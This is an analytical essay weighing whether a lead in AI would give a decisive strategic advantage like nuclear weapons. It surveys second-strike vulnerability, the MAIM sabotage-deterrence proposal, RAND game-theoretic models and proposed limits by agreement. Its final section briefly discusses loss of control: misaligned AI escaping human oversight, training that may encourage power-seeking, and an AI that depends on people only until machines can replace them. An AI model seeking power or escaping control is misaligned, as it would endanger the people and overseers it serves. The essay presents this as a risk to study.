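The argument that it would usually has three steps: nuclear weapons transformed the balance of power, AI will be at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, and so whichever country leads in AI will have a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this advantage as a country's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely. For the advantage to last that long, the argument must also assume that beyond some point the leader can keep or widen its lead permanently, as *The three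 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains.

Most of these writers have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better.

### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument much of its present form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, describes a scenario in which billions of automated scientists make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Its main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just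 as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win a conventional war against a state without nuclear weapons, but it is little evidence about a state that has them. Later events have also weakened Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence, which was Israel's success against Iran's attack of April 2024. Many more missiles got through that October, and they would have ruined Israel if they had carried nuclear warheads.

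Some later writers have made even stronger claims. Zweibelson (2026), writing for Marine Corps University Press, called AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, exceeding even the nuclear precedents. The best recent statement of the case, Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), is more modest and relies on falling costs rather than on inventions that nobody can yet imagine. It argues that destroying a rival's whole arsenal in a surprise attack was never physically impossible, only far too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors that such an attack needs, while its rival would still be paying the old prices for submarines and missiles.

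The tenfold saving is the forecast's weak point. Pimpale used the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research, development and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and purchased parts. Pimpale gave a reason to expect some saving there. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, mostly for engineering and testing, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The same may be true of many specialised parts, but the forecast holds only if it is true of nearly everything in a missile or satellite.

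### What being first to the bomb was worth

A participant in an online forum disputed the first step of the argument in the summer of 2024. The forum was discussing a critic of Aschenbrenner who had argued that governments would not need to take over the AI industry. Someone compared the advantage of reaching AGI first with the extreme advantage of getting the atomic bomb first, and the participant asked what that advantage had been. They argued that the United States was already the dominant industrial power after the war, that nuclear weapons did not decide any of the wars it then fought, and that regional powers without the bomb kept challenging it. They also cited Sechser's data, in which threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded less often than threats by other states.

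A supporter of Aschenbrenner replied that nobody had seriously considered invading the United States since 1945, and that the Viet Cong had only made staying worse for the Americans than leaving. The supporter agreed that nuclear weapons are in some sense defensive, because the consequences of using one are too terrible for a war of conquest, but thought AI would probably be different. It could produce many technologies for attack, defence and persuasion, many of them much subtler than a nuclear bomb.

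The historical record supports the view that nuclear weapons protect their owners from conquest. It gives much less support to claim 4, that they let a state get its way by making threats. Even the American nuclear monopoly did not keep Stalin from blockading Berlin. A technology as powerful as nuclear weapons might therefore make a state safe without making it dominant. The supporter answered that AI would be more usable than nuclear weapons. That could well be right, but then nuclear history is no longer evidence that AI would give a decisive advantage, and the argument has to rest on what AI itself can do.

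The critic who started the discussion had compared AI to electricity instead. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet armies are only customers of the electricity industry and keep secret just the last few steps of making a weapon. This comparison does not make AI less important. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer, made for merchant shipping, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

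General-purpose technologies usually take a long time to have large military effects, unlike the atomic bomb, which had them as soon as it was used on Hiroshima. A Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and deterrence points out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb a technology often mattered more than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it.

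### Why AI is a different kind of weapon

Conventional war has persisted in the nuclear age largely because even a small nuclear strike is an enormous escalation, a nuclear-armed victim can retaliate, and few opponents believe a nuclear threat over a minor dispute.

AI does not have the first of these limits. A government can use it to aim one artillery shell, steer a thousand drones or plan the supply of an army. Cyber attacks are the clearest example of this range. Governments use them in peacetime to read a rival's plans, stop a factory for a day or wreck machinery, usually without admitting it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, suggests that a country with a large AI lead could use such attacks to keep damaging a rival's industry and military research. Each attack would be deniable and too small to justify war, but together they would widen the lead.

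Cyber weapons could also make war less attractive. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a government can rarely be sure that nobody has tampered with its own systems, which makes any complicated operation riskier to start. Fearon expected this to make peace slightly more likely if both sides had roughly equal cyber capabilities. But a country that could clean its own networks and disable its enemy's would have a real advantage, at least for a while.

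A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one if it is secure enough to be used in retaliation, but there is no reason to expect the same of AI. A state with much weaker AI could have its drones defeated and its cyber attacks blocked, so a large gap in AI might matter far more than a large gap in warheads. But a lead in AI may be hard to keep. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived, and Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal the leading American systems.

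The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be credibility. No American president would fire a nuclear missile over a reef in the South China Sea, but one might well send autonomous drones that put no American lives at risk. Threats based on AI would therefore be easier to believe in the kind of dispute where nuclear threats have failed. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that if nuclear deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, but it could expect to win proxy wars and might start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would lose much of its ability to project force abroad.

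This is the situation Snyder described, and Powell's objection still applies. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leading country would have to hold back some of its AI-equipped forces.

AI would thus be more likely to transform conventional forces than to make them irrelevant. Countries would still have to build drones, missiles and sensors and get them to the battlefield, and an army without them might become as obsolete as cavalry. Fearon expected AI to favour the defender on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. Winning battles also does not settle who governs afterwards. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan as examples.

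### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Nuclear history may still offer lessons for governing AI, even if it cannot show whether AI will be decisive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. They cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many critics consider the comparison misleading. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

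Hatz accepted these differences but argued that most uses of the comparison do not require close similarity. Deterrence theory provides precise terms for describing a rivalry, including how an AI rivalry differs from a nuclear one. Past failures of nuclear diplomacy serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead would probably look just as unfair to its rivals. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed giving up the bomb.

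The review is better evidence about how scholars use the comparison than about whether it is sound. Hatz left out works that did not engage with a nuclear case or theory and works that made no recommendations for AI, so the sample leans towards scholars who had already found the nuclear past useful. Even so, these scholars tended to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon.

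### Would existing arsenals cancel an AI lead?

Existing nuclear weapons may matter more here than the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Fearon argued that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, citing North Korea as an example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A much richer and better-armed America would face the same obstacle unless AI made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived.

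Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani divided the problem slightly differently, into three ways of defeating a second-strike capability:

| Method | How AI might help | How a defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find and destroy the weapons | Combine data from satellites, sonar and underwater drones | Decoys, jamming, more launchers that move more often |
| Cut leaders off from the weapons | Find flaws in warning and command networks | Isolated networks, backup channels, wider authority to launch |
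| Shoot down the surviving missiles | Make interceptors much cheaper | More warheads, manoeuvring missiles, delivery by other means |

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. Pimpale thought radar satellites might detect their wakes, lasers might reach submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow the submarines. The Modern War Institute essay observed that AI could also help the submarines, for example by running drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

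An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to find all of the other country's submarines and mobile launchers, because one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If the country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent. Raising the figure to 99 per cent for each submarine gives about 90 per cent, but if the country also has 100 mobile launchers that are equally likely to be destroyed, the chance of destroying everything falls to about 33 per cent. In practice the chances may not be independent, since a breakthrough in sensors could improve all of them at once and an undetected flaw could make the whole attack fail.

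*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to value victory before a first strike made sense. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike, the value has to be at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, victory would have to be worth at least 102 when the strike has an even chance of success. The threshold falls to about 6 at 95 per cent and about 2 at 99 per cent. Better technology could therefore make a first strike much more tempting, if leaders trusted the estimated chance of success.

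Leaders would have little reason to trust an AI's prediction that a disarming strike would succeed. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's real arsenal, and Fearon could not see how AGI would reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Lalwani doubted that a president would trust a computer's conclusion that it had found every Chinese weapon. A 95 per cent chance of destroying every weapon is also very different from the certainty of destroying 95 per cent of them, which would leave China with about 31 warheads.

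*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this standoff with a race to AGI, which it models as having no threat of retaliation because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. But this dominance is an assumption of the model, and Fearon disputes it.

Missile defence has the same problem of scale. In Pimpale's example, an enemy missile costs $1 million. The defence cannot keep up if stopping it takes a $10 million interceptor, but it can if the interceptor costs $100,000. However, most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Pimpale, because the same interceptors could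 also be used against missiles launched elsewhere, and a successful first strike would leave fewer missiles to stop. But a country could still overwhelm the interceptors by launching its surviving missiles together from a small area, or it could avoid missiles altogether, as Russia intends to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

A cyber attack might be quicker and cheaper, but disabling a command network is usually temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or the government before the defender recovered. Goldstein and Salib added that the weapons themselves are old-fashioned and not connected to any network, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable. They worried more about the response of a frightened government, which might let more officers order a launch or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically if the leadership is killed.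 Both measures would help preserve deterrence but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

### Could defenders respond in time?

Fearon and Pimpale agreed that defenders would respond. Fearon thought there are many good countermeasures, several of them simple. Pimpale thought a country far behind in AI would pay more for each new silo than its rival would pay to defeat it, so building more weapons would help only for a time. Goldstein and Salib left the question open. All three positions depend on how large the AI lead is and how long it lasts.

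Existing programmes give some reason for concern because they move slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. Pruet and colleagues considered a scenario in which AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Ten years of research would then produce a century's worth of progress, and the new submarines are supposed to serve until late in this century.

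Attackers face delays too. Winter-Levy expected testing, training and new military procedures to slow them down even if the technology arrived overnight. An attacker that filled the oceans with sensors or built thousands of interceptors would also give its rivals years of warning. Better analysis of data a country already collects is more worrying, because it could make mobile launchers easier to find and outsiders might not notice. However, covering roads with netting or building decoys would take less than a decade and would make the analysis less certain again.

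The answer probably also differs from country to country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects China to keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry and could adapt. Russia has a far larger arsenal but little AI, so its weapons might protect it only for a while as its economy and conventional forces fell behind. The smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable. This is plausible, but it is in tension with Fearon's example of North Korea, which is one of the smallest.

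Fearon had doubted the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues raised a more basic objection, replying that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compared people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is a fair warning against certainty, because Fearon's arguments are strong against the methods described so far but cannot exclude an entirely new one. But the same ignorance is also a reason not to predict that a new method will appear. Even if one did, its owner would still have to decide whether to risk its own cities on a weapon it had never tried against the real target.

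A government might act on a mistaken fear of losing its deterrent. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND volume, argued that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Brundage warned in the same volume that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its weapons. Kreps thought the long period of uncertainty before AGI was the greater danger, and that faster, more open progress might shorten it. Fearon considered a planned attack out of the blue unlikely and worried more about two frightened governments in a crisis.

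The country that is behind in AI has a reason to hurry. Pimpale argued that sabotaging the leader's chips, data or training runs would work only if it started before the leader had the AI it needed. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to base deterrence on the threat of such sabotage.

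## Can nuclear-style deterrence restrain a race for advanced AI?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could either use the system to dominate every other country or lose control of it and bring disaster on all of them. A government that believed this would try to sabotage the project before the rival could finish it. If every major power expected such sabotage, none would gain much from a bid for dominance.

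### What states would threaten, and when

MAIM's clearest target is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do all the work of designing their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains why this would alarm even a country only slightly behind. If one country starts a recursion six months before its rival and the recursion makes its research ten times faster, it will have made five years' worth of progress by the time the rival starts.

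Rivals would respond in steps, beginning with espionage. They would then covertly sabotage the project, for example by spoiling a training run, before openly attacking data centres over computer networks. If that failed, they could destroy data centres or power plants with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. The main players would be the United States and China, but Hendrycks and Khoja thought a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

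This kind of deterrence requires states to see roughly what their rivals are doing. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also described security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. It is harder to know what the AI inside can do, or whether people still direct its research. The proposal therefore includes inspections of data centres, partly by AI, and ways to verify where advanced chips are. States would also agree not to protect their projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.

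### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compared the two arrangements in detail. The table uses several of their points.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival thinks could soon bring dominance or escape control |
| How visible the trigger is | Radar and satellites detect missiles in flight | Large data centres are visible, but the AI's abilities are much less so |
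| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its project, or some months or years of progress, unless the conflict widens |
| Whether the target knows who responded | Almost certainly | Perhaps not, if the sabotage is covert |
| How long the threat lasts | As long as the weapons can survive a first strike | Until AI projects become too well protected or too small to find |

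The timing of the response changes what makes deterrence stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, wrote that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides' AI projects to remain vulnerable to a first strike. Making data centres impossible to damage would therefore weaken MAIM, even though making submarines impossible to find strengthens mutual assured destruction.

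Hendrycks and Khoja replied that they had used the nuclear comparison mainly to explain the idea. They said MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because a state that expects sabotage has reason for caution whoever is responsible. They thought MAIM was more like the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison looks worse now than it did in September 2025, because further attacks on Iran have not produced a stable standoff, even though Iran, unlike China, cannot strike American cities.

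The damage that MAIM threatens is also much smaller than that of nuclear retaliation. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, pointed out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage of an AI project is mostly deterrence by denial, and that developers can usually go back to a saved copy of their model. Critics at RAND added that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

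A rough calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a project. Let V be the value of success, c the cost of the project, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and h any further harm that the rival inflicts. The project is worth attempting if (1 − s)V − c − sh is greater than zero. If V is 20, c is 1 and h is 0, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it. If the rival also threatens wider attacks that raise h to 20, a success rate of just under half is enough. For this reason, MIRI argued that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, which is more dangerous.

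Even if sabotage worked nine times in ten, a state that could keep rebuilding would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM could be useful without stopping a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hoped to delay the most destabilising projects for some years while states built a better verification system. Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the standoff to last for decades.

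### Would rivals keep fighting below the line?

Nuclear deterrence has not prevented small wars, as the stability-instability paradox would suggest. If MAIM worked similarly, states would avoid an open bid for dominance but keep spying on each other, damaging each other's projects and improving their own AI in steps too small to justify an attack. This inference from nuclear history has not been tested in a real AI rivalry.

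Some writers on AI have reached similar conclusions by other routes. MIRI described two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. These were only a few games, and players risk much less than governments do, but the results match what the inference predicts.

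MIRI also warned of "salami slicing", as did Wildeford and Delaney. This is when a state approaches a forbidden goal in small steps. If each new model made AI research 15 per cent faster than the one before, no single model would seem worth a war, but ten in a row would make research about four times as fast. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, noted that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on another country's data centres would be a radical change. Steady conflict therefore seems most likely to take the form of cyberattacks.

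Conflict below the threshold for retaliation is a bigger problem for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence. Many small advances in AI could add up to the capability that MAIM is supposed to prevent, whereas seizing hilltops at Kargil did not bring Pakistan any closer to being able to destroy India.

Hendrycks and Khoja would accept some of this conflict as part of the design. They saw early, mild sabotage as a way to tell a rival that it was nearing a line. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counted stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Steady espionage might stop either side from getting far ahead, but it would do little to slow AI development, since the thief would have a better model to build on.

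### Would anyone believe the threat?

MAIM's defenders and critics disagree about how clear the line has to be. MIRI argued that an intelligence recursion might run too fast for rivals to notice and respond, and that waiting for one leaves almost no room for error. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line if this proved too optimistic. MIRI considered this circular, because a state would need the inspections to make its threats believable and the threats to obtain the inspections. It preferred a more visible line, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, though this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

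Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that a vague red line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may not have wanted to. The war in Ukraine is a better test. Russia's vague nuclear threats probably delayed some Western weapons deliveries, but they did not stop Ukraine from invading Kursk.

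A government must also be willing to carry out the threat. Mazarr argued that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war even if it used only a cyberattack to disable an American project.

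Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the stakes would be much higher than in an ordinary dispute, because a state facing a rival's superintelligence would be defending its survival. They also expected governments to change their minds about what counts as aggression, much as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. This answer works only if leaders believe superintelligence could end their country's independence. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect their countries, leaders have much less reason to risk a war over a data centre.

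Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China responds. The estimates were a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together these imply about a 25 per cent chance that China acts and the United States backs down, and a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States does not, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one person's guesses, and the steps may not be independent, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected strong retaliation.

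### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) were more sympathetic to deterrence than most critics. They thought it could slow AI but not stop it, because better algorithms and chips would keep shrinking the data centre that a dangerous project needs. Sabotage might also become harder as governments protected their projects, perhaps using AI to find and fix security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, only missiles would remain, and a state might start a nuclear war by firing them at a building where it mistakenly believed its rival was training a dangerous system.

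MAIM also works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. Each government has to think the other is frightened enough to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compared this with a familiar danger in nuclear crises, that someone has not been told.

They still did not reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they could not say which risk was greater. Deterrence might at least buy time for safety research if a catastrophe or a decisive lead seemed close. They preferred international agreements that states could verify and enforce.

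Part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument concerns the incentives to race, which people often describe as a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. They thought these payoffs overstated the benefits of racing, so they lowered the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1.

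That removes the temptation to race alone, since a country that does so gets 3, no more than it gets if neither races. But if the other country races, racing still gives 1 instead of 0, so on these numbers it never does worse than holding back. Their case for restraint therefore depends heavily on the further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They offered some support for this, arguing that neither public statements nor investment suggested in 2025 that China was racing to AGI, and that an American race might persuade it to start.

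### RAND's alternatives

RAND published a more pessimistic model in June 2026. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a game between the United States and China. Root began with a single round in which each country chooses between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but sabotage is each side's best choice. Root then added "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition made the rivalry less stable.

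The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate by letting them punish cheating in later rounds. One possible explanation is that a breakthrough could end the game, so the loser would have no later round in which to punish the winner.

Cooperation became possible in Root's model when the players also shared growing risks from misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems. To illustrate how this could happen, with numbers that are not Root's, suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a side that sabotages alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does. But suppose each side's sabotage also increases a shared danger, perhaps because stolen models spread and hurried laboratories skip safety tests. If the danger added by one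 side's sabotage lowers each side's payoff by more than 1, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other side does.

Whether this describes the real rivalry depends on how leaders judge the shared danger. Root also treated each country as a single player, although private companies make many of the important decisions about American AI.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand the race instead of trying to win it or slow it down. "Rideout" is a term from nuclear strategy for surviving a first strike. They wanted the United States to make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. This would reduce what a rival could gain by attacking first and make it less dangerous for the United States to fall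 briefly behind.

Mazarr's essay, also from RAND, combined resilience with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr expected superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single advance would justify a war. The salami-slicing objection to MAIM rests on the same expectation, but Mazarr found gradual progress mostly reassuring because it gives the lagging country time to adapt.

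These strategies would be hard to combine with MAIM. Spreading out and protecting data centres is central to resilience, but it would weaken a rival's threat to destroy them. If MAIM's supporters are right that superintelligence could give one country a permanent lead, these measures could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller's case is stronger if leads are temporary and AI spreads quickly. Even then, their strategy would not slow the development of systems that might escape human control.

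### Limits by agreement

In November 2026 the leaders of two American AI companies proposed limits that do not rest on threats. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would slow the kind of automated research that MAIM is meant to deter.

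Agreed limits also require a way to measure a model's capabilities. OpenAI's leaders suggested a score for how well a model predicts text. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies could easily game this score and that it leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

An agreement between countries would be even harder. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so checking one would expose secrets about the other. They proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel and set standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage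 might therefore help enforce an agreement, but it could also destroy the trust that governments need to reach one.

### Accidents and loss of control

Threats work on people who can choose and have something to lose. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could indirectly reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, if fear of sabotage kept governments from starting an intelligence recursion. But it would not prevent a loss of control in a project that rivals had tolerated or never noticed, because the people in charge would not have chosen that outcome.

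Threatening the AI itself might not work either. An AI that needed people to run power stations and replace its chips would have some reason not to harm them, but only until machines could do that work. An AI whose goals did not depend on its own survival would lack that reason from the start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that deterrence could even make misaligned AI more likely. Rivals in a standoff would want systems that were good at outmanoeuvring an enemy, and training for that might encourage the systems to seek power. But a slower race would give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not say which effect would be larger.

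Nuclear accidents are a closer precedent for this problem than nuclear deterrence. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One completed most of the steps to an explosion before a single low-voltage switch stopped it. The Soviet Union had no part in the accident, so no threat of retaliation could have prevented it. Deterrence helped cause it, because the US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.
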